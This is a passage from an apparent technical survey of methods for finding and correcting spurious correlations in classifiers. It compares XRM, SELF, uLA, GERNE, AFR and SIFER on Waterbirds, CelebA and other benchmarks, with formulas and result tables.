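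EIIL, whose results on the two worlds of coloured digits appear above, searches for the split that most violates invariance. It gives each example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_{e=1}^{2}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i), y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

Here f(x_i) is the output of the fixed reference model, and w is a single number that scales all outputs, so a larger w makes every prediction more confident. More confidence lowers the loss on images that the model classifies correctly and raises it on images that it misclassifies. These effects partly cancel if an environment contains both kinds of image, so the sum is largest when the two kinds are in separate environments.

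With two classes, this means that the best split separates correctly classified examples from misclassified ones. EIIL's signal is then nearly the same as that of *Just Train Twice*, and it has the same weakness. If the reference model has fitted every training example, no misclassified ones remain, so EIIL also stops training the reference model early.

### Confident mistakes on held-out examples

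In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) split the training set into random halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each, so that every example gets a prediction from a network that hasn't trained on it and can't have memorised it.

This alone isn't enough. An ERM network's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group is about 62% on new images, so its errors would miss more than half of that group. The method (XRM, for cross-risk minimisation) makes the twins more biased by changing the labels as they train:

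1. For each example, take the prediction of the twin that doesn't train on it. Write p for the probability it gives to its preferred class and K for the number of classes.
2. Replace the example's label with this preferred class, with probability (p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1).
3. Train the other twin on the new label, and repeat.

With two classes, a prediction with p = 0.9 replaces the label 80% of the time, one with p = 0.6 does so 20% of the time, and a pure guess never does. If the prediction already matches the label, nothing changes. So if one twin confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the other twin will soon be trained on it as a landbird. The twins stop receiving examples that contradict the background rule and come to rely on it more.

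After training, XRM flags every example for which at least one twin's prediction differs from the original label. It can do the same for validation examples, which neither twin has trained on.

On Waterbirds, almost all label changes were in the two smallest groups, and no landbird on land was flagged. A test with collages shows that the twins become more biased. Pezeshki and colleagues stacked digits on photographs of other objects, with the digit matching the label in 99% of the training images, and then blanked out the digits. An ERM network's output still varied somewhat with the rest of the image, but an XRM network's hardly varied. They found that both the division into halves and the label changes were essential to the method's performance.

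XRM needs no stopping point because the label changes level off. Pezeshki and colleagues choose its settings without group labels, by picking the twins with the most changed labels.

XRM still depends on networks learning the spurious feature first. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with the same correlations as worlds A and B. XRM followed by Group DRO on its pseudo-groups raised test accuracy from ERM's 37% to 71% when the digit's shape was the right feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was.

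### Disagreement between two models

All of these signals except clustering compare a prediction with the label. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, compare two predictions instead. Their method (SELF, for selective last-layer finetuning) takes n examples from held-out data, choosing those with the highest cost:

$$D = \arg\max_{S \subseteq X,\; |S| = n} \; \sum_{x \in S} c\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

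They test four versions. In two of them, f is an ERM network, fully trained in one and stopped early in the other, g is the correct label, and c is the cross-entropy loss, so the method picks the worst mistakes. In the other two, f is the fully trained network, and g is either an early-stopped copy or the same network with some units of its last layer randomly switched off (dropout). Here c is the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. These two versions select by disagreement, so they need no labels until the n examples have been chosen.

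The argument for using disagreement between the half-trained and final networks is that it works whichever of the two is more biased. Early-stopping methods assume that the half-trained network is. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite, with worst-group accuracy falling as training went on. In that case, the examples the early network gets wrong are not the ones the final network will fail on, but the two networks still disagree about examples where the spurious attribute matters. For a simplified linear last layer, they prove that disagreement is higher on minority examples regardless of which model relies more on the spurious feature.

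They also found that the worst groups made up a larger share of the selected examples than of the held-out data as a whole. It is less clear how useful the selections are. The table shows worst-group accuracy after finetuning the last layer on each selection and choosing the model with group-labelled validation data. It omits Waterbirds, where the held-out data are already balanced between backgrounds within each class and all versions score between 91% and 93%.

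| How SELF selects examples | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Mistakes of the final network | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Mistakes of the early-stopped network | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreement under dropout | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreement with the early-stopped network | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

On CivilComments, selecting examples by disagreement with the early-stopped network beats selecting them by either kind of mistake by at least 13 points, but random selection does just as well. The gap therefore shows only that selecting by mistakes works poorly on this dataset. On CelebA, disagreement beats random selection by about 4 to 6 points, and random selection has a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. On MultiNLI, selecting by mistakes works best.

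### A signal that survives convergence

Most detection methods look at early training because converged networks have almost no training loss on any example. Kumar found a difference between bias-aligned examples and the others that remains after convergence. The idea is that a network classifies bias-aligned examples by a rule that many of them share but fits the others one by one, and that these individual fits are more fragile.

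The test runs a fully trained ERM network on every training image, with and without blurring, and flags the images whose predicted class changes. The blur spans 21 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours. Each image needs only two predictions, and there is no stopping point or threshold to choose.

On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, the two bias-conflicting groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 images flagged this way, 169 were bias-conflicting, which gives a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. The recall is higher than that of the error set in *Just Train Twice* and the precision somewhat lower, without any group labels.

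Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four pseudo-groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups instead of the pseudo-groups raised it to 85.8%.

This is one run on one dataset, with one blur size and no comparison with other detection methods under the same conditions. Kumar's preliminary tests suggest the signal is weaker earlier in training.

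It is also unclear whether memorisation explains why the test works. Blurring a waterbird on land removes much of the bird but leaves the forest, so a network that had properly learned to recognise birds might also change its prediction. If so, the test works because the spurious attribute survives blurring better than the true feature. It could then fail on a dataset where the spurious attribute is a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray. Trying other perturbations, or datasets with other biases, would help to settle this.

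### Mislabelled and merely hard examples

A mislabelled example looks very much like one that breaks the correlation. If someone has labelled a landbird on land as a waterbird, a biased network will predict "landbird", have a high loss on the example and learn it late.

The formula of Garg and colleagues also gives an estimate of the harm from wrong labels. Suppose the reference model follows the background perfectly, but a random 2% of the labels are wrong. The model then appears to err on 2% of the bias-aligned images and 98% of the bias-conflicting ones, as if ε were 0.02. On Waterbirds-like data, 28% of the flagged images would be mislabelled. If only 0.5% of the examples were bias-conflicting, that share would rise to 80%.

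Researchers who study label noise use the same signals for the opposite purpose. Nam and colleagues connect their loss curves to earlier findings that networks fit randomly labelled examples late. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that CrossSplit, a method for training on noisy labels, trains two networks on separate halves of the data, as XRM does. CrossSplit treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign of a wrong label and corrects the label, whereas XRM treats it as a sign of a bias-conflicting example, which later training should emphasise. The mistake alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right. Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the training data contain no wrong labels, but even Waterbirds is known to have some.

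Correctly labelled examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the bias. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the unflagged images were typical ones, such as planes in blue skies and deer on green landscapes. The flagged planes and deer were less typical, sometimes in their backgrounds and possibly in other ways. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that selecting misclassified examples picks the hardest or noisiest ones, while selecting by disagreement picks the most uncertain ones. In some of their runs on MultiNLI, the last layer couldn't learn any of the misclassified examples selected.

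Kumar argues that false positives are fairly harmless, since giving extra weight to a bias-aligned image hurts less than overlooking a bias-conflicting one. An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. When they replaced every image in their Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which indicates that the mix of groups mattered, not the difficulty of the individual images.

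But precision also seems to matter in Kumar's results. About 34% of the flagged landbirds were bias-conflicting, compared with about 51% of the flagged waterbirds. Retraining raised accuracy on landbirds on water by 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 points with true group labels. For waterbirds on land, the gains were 23.5 and 28.5 points. This is what one would expect if false positives dilute the pseudo-groups, but it is a single run, and other differences between the classes could explain the result. Neither experiment covers mislabeled examples, which teach the network something false when they get extra weight.

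One way to tell bias from noise is to look for a feature that the errors share, since randomly mislabelled images shouldn't share one. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) do this for a trained network, using held-out images with class labels only. They break down the network's internal activations into a small number of "concepts", which people can inspect by looking at the image patches that activate each one most. For every misclassified image, they compute the small change in activations that would make the prediction more correct. A concept scores high if this change tends to add it to images the network wrongly left out of a class and remove it from images the network wrongly included.

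On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts were mostly backgrounds, and on average background made up more than 80% of their most activating patches. On CelebA, the high-scoring concepts were only weakly related to gender, with an average correlation of 0.16. Vitry and colleagues suggest that their method has trouble capturing an attribute as abstract as gender, and that the small number of blond people in the data may make this harder.

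## How are the found examples used in training?

The simplest use of flagged examples is to give them more weight when training the final classifier. *Just Train Twice* trains a new network on all the training data, with a loss that Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{1}{|E^c|}\sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

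Here E is the first network's error set, E^c is the rest of the training set, and λ is a setting the developer chooses. On Waterbirds, E contains about 257 images and E^c about 4,538. With λ = 1, the two sets have equal total weight, so each image in E counts about 18 times as much as an image in E^c.

The precision of the error set limits how much of the training weight can shift to bias-conflicting images. About 46% of the flagged images are bias-conflicting, compared with 2.7% of the others. With λ = 1, bias-conflicting images therefore carry about 24% of the total weight, up from 5% in standard training. A larger λ raises this share towards 46% but never above it, because the false positives gain weight at the same rate.

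Drawing the flagged examples more often (upsampling) has the same effect on average as upweighting them. Subsetting instead discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. With true group labels, this would leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

### Why a large network can memorise upweighted examples

A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. With the cross-entropy loss, each training example pushes up the logit of its correct class with a strength of w(1 − p_y), where w is the example's weight and p_y is the probability the network gives to that class. If a waterbird on land has a weight of 18, this strength is 16.2 when p_y is 0.1 but only 0.018 when p_y reaches 0.999. An ordinary image with a weight of 1 and a p_y of 0.9 then has a larger effect, with a strength of 0.1.

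A high weight therefore makes the network fit an image sooner but does little to keep it from memorising that image, and the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) shows how this can happen with group DRO on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy stayed close to 100% on the training images but became unstable on validation images after about 100 passes through the data.

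Better detection would not solve this problem. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) balanced the training data using the true groups, but worst-group accuracy still fell dramatically during training on CelebA and CivilComments, with both upsampling and upweighting. To train on all four CelebA groups equally often, a network has to train on each blond man about 52 times as often as each woman who isn't blond. Subsetting avoided the drop in worst-group accuracy, but in related runs that balanced only the classes, it had lower average accuracy than the alternatives. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data.

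Methods that upweight examples therefore usually need early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights, and the developer has to tune these together with the method's own settings. *Just Train Twice* adds two settings, the length of the first training and the upweighting factor λ. Learning from Failure, which computes a weight for every example as it trains, adds the exponent q in its biased network's loss.

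These methods also lose accuracy on the large groups, where the spurious attribute helps. Tsirigotis and colleagues list *Just Train Twice* at 93.6% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 97.3% and 95.6% for ERM. Learning from Failure loses nothing on Waterbirds (97.5%) but almost 10 points on CelebA (86.0%). Both methods were tuned on group-labelled validation data, while ERM used no group labels.

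### Adjusting the logits instead of the weights

The method of Tsirigotis and colleagues, uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment), gives every example the same weight but adds a fixed term to the network's logits during training. It is easiest to follow if the spurious attribute z is known. If h_θ(x)_y is the network's logit for class y, the training loss uses the probabilities

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, z) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \log \hat p(y \mid z)\big)$$

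where p̂(y | z) is the share of class y among the training examples with attribute z. On Waterbirds, 56 of the 3,554 images with a land background show waterbirds. That is 1.6%, and the logarithm of this share is −4.15. The other terms follow in the same way.

| Background | Added to the "landbird" logit | Added to the "waterbird" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | −0.02 | −4.15 |
| Water | −1.91 | −0.16 |

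When the network's own logits are still equal for both classes, the added terms give a landbird on land a probability of 98.4% for its correct class and a waterbird on land only 1.6%. Each waterbird on land therefore has 62 times as much influence on the network's update as each landbird on land. Since there are 62 times as many landbirds on land, the two groups have equal total influence, and training does not push the network to associate land with landbirds.

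Unlike a weight, the added term still matters when the network fits the training data closely. To reach a probability of 99% for a waterbird on land, the network's own "waterbird" logit must exceed its "landbird" logit by 8.7. For a landbird on land, the "landbird" logit only has to be higher by 0.5. The network could still memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, but only with the larger margin.

The probability of a class given an image depends on how common the class is against that background and on the evidence in the rest of the image. During training, the added term accounts for how common the class is, which leaves the network to learn from the rest of the image. At test time the developer drops the term, so the network classifies as if both classes were equally common against every background.

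#### Replacing the attribute with a proxy

Without group labels, uLA has to estimate z. It does so in four steps:

1. Train a base network on the images without any labels. The usual choice is MoCoV2+, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features and different images different ones.
2. Freeze this network and train a linear classifier (a "linear probe") on its features, using the class labels. The probe's predicted class ŷ_bias is the proxy for z.
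3. Estimate p̂(y | ŷ_bias), the share of each class among the training images for which the probe predicts a given class.
4. Starting from the base network, train the final classifier with η log p̂(y | ŷ_bias) added to its logits, where η controls the strength of the adjustment.

The probe serves as a biased reference model because a linear classifier can't easily memorise the exceptions, so it tends to use whichever attribute is easiest to read from the features. Tsirigotis and colleagues trained such classifiers on biased data and tested them on group-balanced data. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, a classifier trained to recognise colours was right 96.0% of the time, compared with only 27.0% for one trained to recognise digits.

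The separation is less clean on CelebA, where the figures were 90.6% for gender and 75.4% for hair colour. A classifier that used only gender would get 50% for hair colour, so this classifier also used the hair. If the probe also uses the hair, the added term partly accounts for the true feature, and training pushes the final network less strongly to learn it.

The choice of self-supervised method also affects accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples, group-balanced accuracy was 62.5% with MoCoV2+ and 50.1% with Barlow Twins, both well above ERM's 25.8%.

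#### What the theory guarantees

For the version with known attributes, Tsirigotis and colleagues prove that if the model family contains the true probabilities p(y | x, z), the network that minimises the adjusted loss maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy. The bound is the group-balanced accuracy of a classifier that has to predict both the class and the spurious attribute. A classifier can't get both right more often than it gets the class right, so the bound holds, but it may be loose.

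The proof assumes that the images within each group look the same in training and testing. It also requires that the evidence for each class be separable from the spurious attribute, since the network's logits depend on the image alone. Most importantly, it uses the true values of z, so it does not account for errors in the proxy. Tsirigotis and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to compare the proxy with the true attribute. The difference was small on CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10 but large on a third dataset, whose training set lacks some groups.

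The settings for Waterbirds also differ from the theory. The search yielded η = 3.0, the highest value tested, whereas the derivation implies η = 1. With a perfect proxy, this would change the −4.15 in the table to −12.45. The probe here uses a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than a self-supervised one, and the probe's training length, also set by the search, was only 50 steps.

uLA lowers average accuracy from 97.3% to 91.5% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 93.9% on CelebA. Besides the usual learning rate and weight penalty, it adds the strength η, a temperature τ that makes the probe's probabilities sharper or flatter before step 3, and the training lengths of the base network and the probe. Tsirigotis and colleagues tried 64 random combinations of settings per dataset, or 128 on Waterbirds, and chose among them without group labels.

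### Extrapolating from two batches

Asaad and colleagues use the flagged examples to estimate a direction in which training becomes less biased. Their method, GERNE (gradient extrapolation for debiased representation learning), draws two batches for every update. Both contain equal numbers from every class. In the biased batch, the groups within each class have the same shares as in the training data, while in the less biased batch the shares are closer to equal. With L_b and L_lb for the losses on these batches, the network minimises

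$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}} = \mathcal{L}_{lb} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{lb} - \mathcal{L}_b)$$

If β is positive, the update goes beyond the less biased batch, in the direction that leads away from the biased one.

On average, this has the same effect as training on a single batch with different group shares. Write α for a group's share of its class in the training data and A for the number of attribute values. In the less biased batch the group's share is α + c(1/A − α), where the setting c controls how far the batch moves towards equal shares. The share that the extrapolated loss simulates is

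$$p_{\text{ext}} = \alpha + c\,(\beta + 1)\left(\frac{1}{A} - \alpha\right)$$

Waterbirds on land make up 5.0% of the waterbirds. With c = 0.5, the simulated share changes with β as follows.

| β | Simulated share of waterbirds on land | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.0% | ERM with balanced classes |
| 0 | 27.5% | the less biased batch alone |
| 1 | 50.0% | drawing equally from both backgrounds |
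| 1.2 | 54.5% | over-representing the small group |

β can't grow without limit, because at some point the simulated share of the largest group becomes negative. On Waterbirds this happens at about β = 3.2. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples the limit is 1.22. Asaad and colleagues found that training there became noisier at β = 1.2 and diverged beyond the limit.

Since GERNE has the same average effect as resampling, any advantage must come from the choice of shares or from the noise in the updates. Asaad and colleagues argue that the noise can help the network avoid solutions that generalise poorly. The benefit seems to vary in their results, which used group labels for the training data. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, tuning β raised group-balanced accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with drawing equally from every group. On BFFHQ, accuracy on bias-conflicting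 images rose from 69.8% to 77.1%.

#### How pure do the pseudo-groups have to be?

Without group labels, GERNE trains a biased network and ranks the examples in each class by the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The fraction t with the lowest probabilities forms a "hard" pseudo-group, and the rest form an "easy" one. GERNE then samples its two batches from these pseudo-groups instead of the true groups.

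Ordinary resampling and upweighting can't raise the bias-conflicting share above its level in the hard pseudo-group, but extrapolation can. Suppose a class has 100 hard images, 40 of them bias-conflicting, and 900 easy images, 10 of them bias-conflicting. Drawing only hard images gives a bias-conflicting share of 40%. With c = 0.5 and β = 5, extrapolation counts the hard images as 130% of the batch and the easy ones as −30%, which gives a share of 52%.

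A negative share rewards the network for a higher loss on the easy examples, which may make training unstable. Asaad and colleagues prove that such shares are attainable, but not that training converges. In this example, keeping both pseudo-groups' shares between 0% and 100% would require β to be at most 3.5.

On Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting examples (249 of 55,000 images), setting the threshold t to 0.0005 left only about 28 images in the hard pseudo-groups, all of them bias-conflicting. GERNE still reached a group-balanced accuracy of roughly 70%, compared with 35% for ERM and 78% for GERNE with true group labels. So a small set of only bias-conflicting examples can give most of the benefit of knowing every group.

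With t = 0.001 and t = 0.003, the hard pseudo-groups contained more bias-conflicting images and almost no others, and a smaller β worked best. At t = 0.01, fewer than 40% of the images in these groups were bias-conflicting, and the best β was higher again. But Asaad and colleagues chose β by test accuracy, so the 70% is too optimistic for a developer who has only biased data. It is also unclear whether 28 examples would be enough for photographs, which vary much more within a class than digits do.

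GERNE adds the hyperparameters c, β and t, along with those of the biased network, and every update requires two batches. It also loses some accuracy on bias-aligned examples. In the Colored MNIST experiments with known groups, the network fitted almost all bias-conflicting training images with both β = 0 and β = 1, but fewer bias-aligned ones with β = 1. Training with β = 1 still generalised better.

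### Refitting only the last layer

The methods described so far train a whole network on the reweighted data. Others refit only the last layer, as DFR does, assuming that an ERM network has already learned the true feature. Two further studies support this assumption.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted an ERM network's features for Waterbirds images. The bias-conflicting groups were more clearly separated from the others in images the network had not trained on than in its training images. They therefore train the features on one part of the data and refit the last layer on another. This makes sense if memorisation distorts the features of the training images, since refitting on those images would fit the last layer to distorted features. Their method needs group labels for the second part.

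De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, leave the weights of an ERM network unchanged and learn only which neurons or filters to remove. They use labels of the spurious attribute to penalise any remaining information about it and to give bias-conflicting examples more weight. The pruned networks are competitive with other debiasing methods on common benchmarks, so the ERM network must already contain much of the necessary information. Finetuning improves them further, so pruning alone doesn't recover everything.

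#### Automatic feature reweighting

Qiu and colleagues refit the last layer without group labels in training. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains an ERM network to convergence on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% to refit the last layer. If p̂_i is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct class of example i, the example's weight is

$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)$$

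where n_y is the number of examples of class y in the 20% split. The last layer φ then minimises

$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(\phi; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert_2^2$$

where φ̂ is the original last layer. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one, which limits both overfitting and the loss of accuracy on bias-aligned examples.

With γ = 0, the weights balance only the classes, and the two bias-conflicting groups of Waterbirds carry about 5% of the total weight. Raising γ to 4.4 increases their share to 46%. At this setting, an example can weigh at most about 81 times (e^4.4) as much as another from the same class, which limits the influence of a single badly misclassified image. The reference model can be fully trained because the weights are computed on images it hasn't seen.

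AFR adds γ, λ and the split proportions as settings, and Qiu and colleagues tune the method with group-labelled validation data. Holding out 20% of the images may make the features slightly worse. But refitting takes less than a minute once the features of the held-out images are stored, so trying many settings is quick.

#### Is it the retraining or the balancing that helps?

LaBonte and colleagues found that class balancing alone can make last-layer retraining effective. The table shows their worst-group accuracies. They retrained on half of the original validation set and merged the eight identities in CivilComments into one attribute, which gives four groups.

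| Method | Group labels used | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | none | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, no balancing | none | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced classes | none | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR | held-out data, for retraining and tuning | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Retraining without balancing did worse than class-balanced ERM on all three datasets. Balancing the classes helped greatly on CelebA and CivilComments, where one class is much larger than the other, but not on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

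LaBonte and colleagues then used only the training data, running class-balanced ERM on 95% of it and class-balanced retraining on the other 5%. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data, without any tuning. They called this a "free lunch" and could not explain the gain, since both parts of the data have the same group imbalance.

Hill and colleagues later offered an explanation for the advantage of retraining a single linear layer. The ERM baseline was trained with classes balanced by upsampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the layer doesn't have this instability, so it can recover the lost accuracy. Most of the advantage disappears when the comparison is with the best class-balanced ERM network.

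They also separately varied the group balance of the training and held-out data, from 1 bias-conflicting example per 20 bias-aligned ones to equal numbers. Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. AFR is consistent with this finding, because its weights make the held-out groups more equal. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

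A modest improvement in group balance can give much of the benefit. LaBonte and colleagues started with a group-balanced held-out set and replaced part of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, they reduced the blond men from 92 to 23 and increased the blond women from 92 to 161. Averaged over four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the full improvement over ERM. Part of this improvement comes from balancing the classes, but the result also helps explain why methods with imprecise detection can work.

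SELF, LaBonte and colleagues' method for selecting examples by disagreement or mistakes, applies the same principle to a much smaller set. It finetunes the existing last layer on the selected examples because a new layer would easily overfit. The disagreement versions sometimes use as few as 20 examples. SELF also requires choosing how many examples to select and the settings of the second model, such as when to stop its training. LaBonte and colleagues make these choices with group-labelled validation data, though they report that 1% of those labels is enough.

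Last-layer retraining seems to lose little accuracy on bias-aligned examples. Hill and colleagues found that average accuracy generally stayed close to that of ERM, even where worst-group accuracy changed considerably.

### Contrastive training across pseudo-groups

Correct-n-Contrast, a method from 2022, changes the features themselves. According to Qiu and colleagues, it trains a first network with a strong penalty on large weights, so that its predictions follow the spurious attribute. It then forms two kinds of pair:

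- Positive pairs have the same class but different predictions. If the first network classifies by background, an example is a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water.
- Negative pairs have different classes but the same prediction, such as a waterbird on land and a landbird on land.

A second network learns to give positive pairs similar features and negative pairs different ones. A standard contrastive loss for this purpose is

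$$-\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k^{+}/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j^{-}/\tau)}$$

where q is the feature vector of one image, k⁺ that of its positive partner, k_j⁻ those of its negative partners, and τ a temperature. The loss is small if q resembles k⁺ more than any k_j⁻. For a waterbird on land, features that represent the background would make it resemble the landbirds on land, so the network can lower the loss only by representing the bird.

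Errors in the pseudo-groups weaken this effect. If the first network misclassifies a waterbird on water, the method can pair it with another waterbird on water that the network classified correctly. Both the bird and the background match, so the pair does not discourage using the background. This could matter in practice, because such images made up more than half of the error set of *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds.

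The method's developers report about ten times the training time of ERM on several datasets. The method also adds hyperparameters for the contrastive loss and for the strength of the first network's penalty. The penalty has to be high enough to prevent a perfect fit but low enough for the network to learn the spurious attribute. Here too, the model loses the help of the spurious attribute on bias-aligned examples, and a developer can't restore it by refitting the last layer if the new features no longer represent the attribute.

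## What can be done when no training example breaks the correlation?

Upweighting and resampling need at least a few bias-conflicting training examples, and some datasets, such as BAR, have none. Suppose every waterbird in Waterbirds appeared on water and every landbird on land. A biased reference model would still make some mistakes, but ρ in the precision formula would be 1, so the precision of the flagged set would be zero no matter when its training stopped. The flagged images would all be bias-aligned ones that are hard for some other reason, such as a blurred waterbird on water. A network can lower its loss on these images by relying even more on the background.

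True group labels wouldn't solve the problem. The standard correction multiplies each example's loss by 1/p(y, z), where p(y, z) is the share of its group in the training data. Tsirigotis and colleagues point out that this works only if the training data contain every combination of class and attribute found in the test data. Their own logit adjustment also fails on fully biased data. If only landbirds appear on land, p̂(waterbird | land) is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. The adjusted probability of "landbird" is then 100% for every landbird on land before training starts, so these examples have zero loss and the network learns nothing from them.

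Methods for this setting therefore either push a network towards features it would otherwise neglect or create the missing examples.

### Erasing simple features from the early layers

SIFER (sieving features for robust learning), the method of Tiwari and Shenoy, assumes that a network computes simple features in its early layers and that these features then crowd out more complex ones in later layers. It attaches a small auxiliary classifier A to an intermediate layer. Write M for the whole network, M_d for the layers below the attachment point, and CE for the cross-entropy loss. An ordinary training step minimises

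$$\alpha_1\,\text{CE}\big(M(x), y\big) + \alpha_2\,\text{CE}\big(A(M_d(x)), y\big)$$

Tiwari and Shenoy block the second term's gradient from reaching the main network, so the term changes only A. A therefore learns to predict the class from existing features, without causing the network to form new ones.

After a fixed number of ordinary steps comes a forgetting step, which freezes A and changes only M_d. With n classes, it minimises

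$$\alpha_3\,\text{CE}\big(A(M_d(x)), u\big), \qquad u = \left(\tfrac{1}{n}, \ldots, \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

This loss is smallest when A gives every class the same probability. With two classes, it is 2.31 if A outputs 99% and 1%, and 0.69 if A outputs 50% and 50%.

A single forgetting step may not remove a feature, because M_d could encode it in a form that the frozen A can't detect. During the next ordinary steps, A can learn to detect the new form, and the next forgetting step then targets that form too. Meanwhile, the main classifier has to learn other features that predict the class.

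The developer must choose where to attach A, how deep to make it, how often to forget, and the loss weights. A deeper A, or one attached to a later layer, can find more complex features, and α₃ controls how strongly the network suppresses them. Tiwari and Shenoy used a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, fixed α₁ at 10, and searched the ranges below. The last column gives the values they selected for BAR using in-distribution validation data.

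| Setting | Range searched | Selected for BAR |
|---|---|---|
| Block after which A is attached | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Depth of A | 1 to 9 | 4 |
| Training steps between forgetting steps | 10 to 90 | 70 |
| α₂ (auxiliary loss) | 0.1 to 100 | 2 |
| α₃ (forgetting loss) | 0.1 to 100 | 4.5 |

To check what the sieve does inside the network, Tiwari and Shenoy trained on the collages of digits and photographs described earlier, froze the network, and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's output. In an ERM network, the early layers contained some information about the photograph, but the later layers lost much of it. With SIFER, the early layers contained less information about the digit, and the later layers contained more about the photograph.

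In another experiment, Tiwari and Shenoy trained SIFER on data in which two features both predicted the class perfectly, then tuned it on validation data in which one of them was random. On coloured digits, SIFER reached 99.5% accuracy from shape alone when the validation colours were random, and 99.6% from colour alone when the validation shapes were random. The training data were the same both times, so the validation data determined which feature the network learned. The validation data had less influence on the collages, where SIFER reached only 62.4% when the digits were random in both validation and test data, compared with 58.1% for ERM.

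Tiwari and Shenoy argue that tuning on validation error makes SIFER at least as good as ERM, since the search includes the option of no forgetting. This holds for data like the validation data. If the validation set is as biased as the training set, a network that uses only the spurious attribute can score perfectly on it, so validation error gives no reason to choose more forgetting. SIFER still outperformed ERM on BAR with such a validation set (65.8% against 35.3%), so its default suppression of simple features must suit that dataset.

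### Training a varied set of models

Teney and colleagues train many classifiers on the same data and penalise any two of them for relying on the same features, instead of trying to decide which features to erase. They measure this overlap with input gradients, which show how much a small change in each input value would change the classifier's score for the class it predicts. A classifier that uses only the digit in a collage has large gradients at the digit's pixels and near-zero gradients elsewhere.

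Let h_k be the input for training example k, either the image itself or features from a shared network, and let g_i*(h_k) be classifier i's highest class score. The full objective is

$$\min \; \sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i^*(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j^*(h_k)$$

where R is the usual classification loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. The dot product is large if both classifiers are sensitive to the same input values in the same direction. It is zero if one uses only the digit and the other only the photograph.

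Teney and colleagues compare gradients instead of network weights because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. Gradients describe how a prediction changes as an input moves away from a training example, so two classifiers that agree on the training data but have different gradients will disagree on inputs that differ from that data. ERM tends to find the simplest solution, so any classifier pushed away from that solution has to be more complex.

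On the collages with four blocks, most of the trained classifiers specialised in one block, and more of them relied on the easy blocks than on the hard ones. Training more models raised the average accuracy of the best model for each block from 73.7% with 8 models to 78.5% with 96. By the same measure, 32 ERM networks reached 62.7%. The same architecture reached 83.9% when only the tested block was informative in training. Common ways to regularise a single network helped little, and the best of them, dropout, reached 65.3%.

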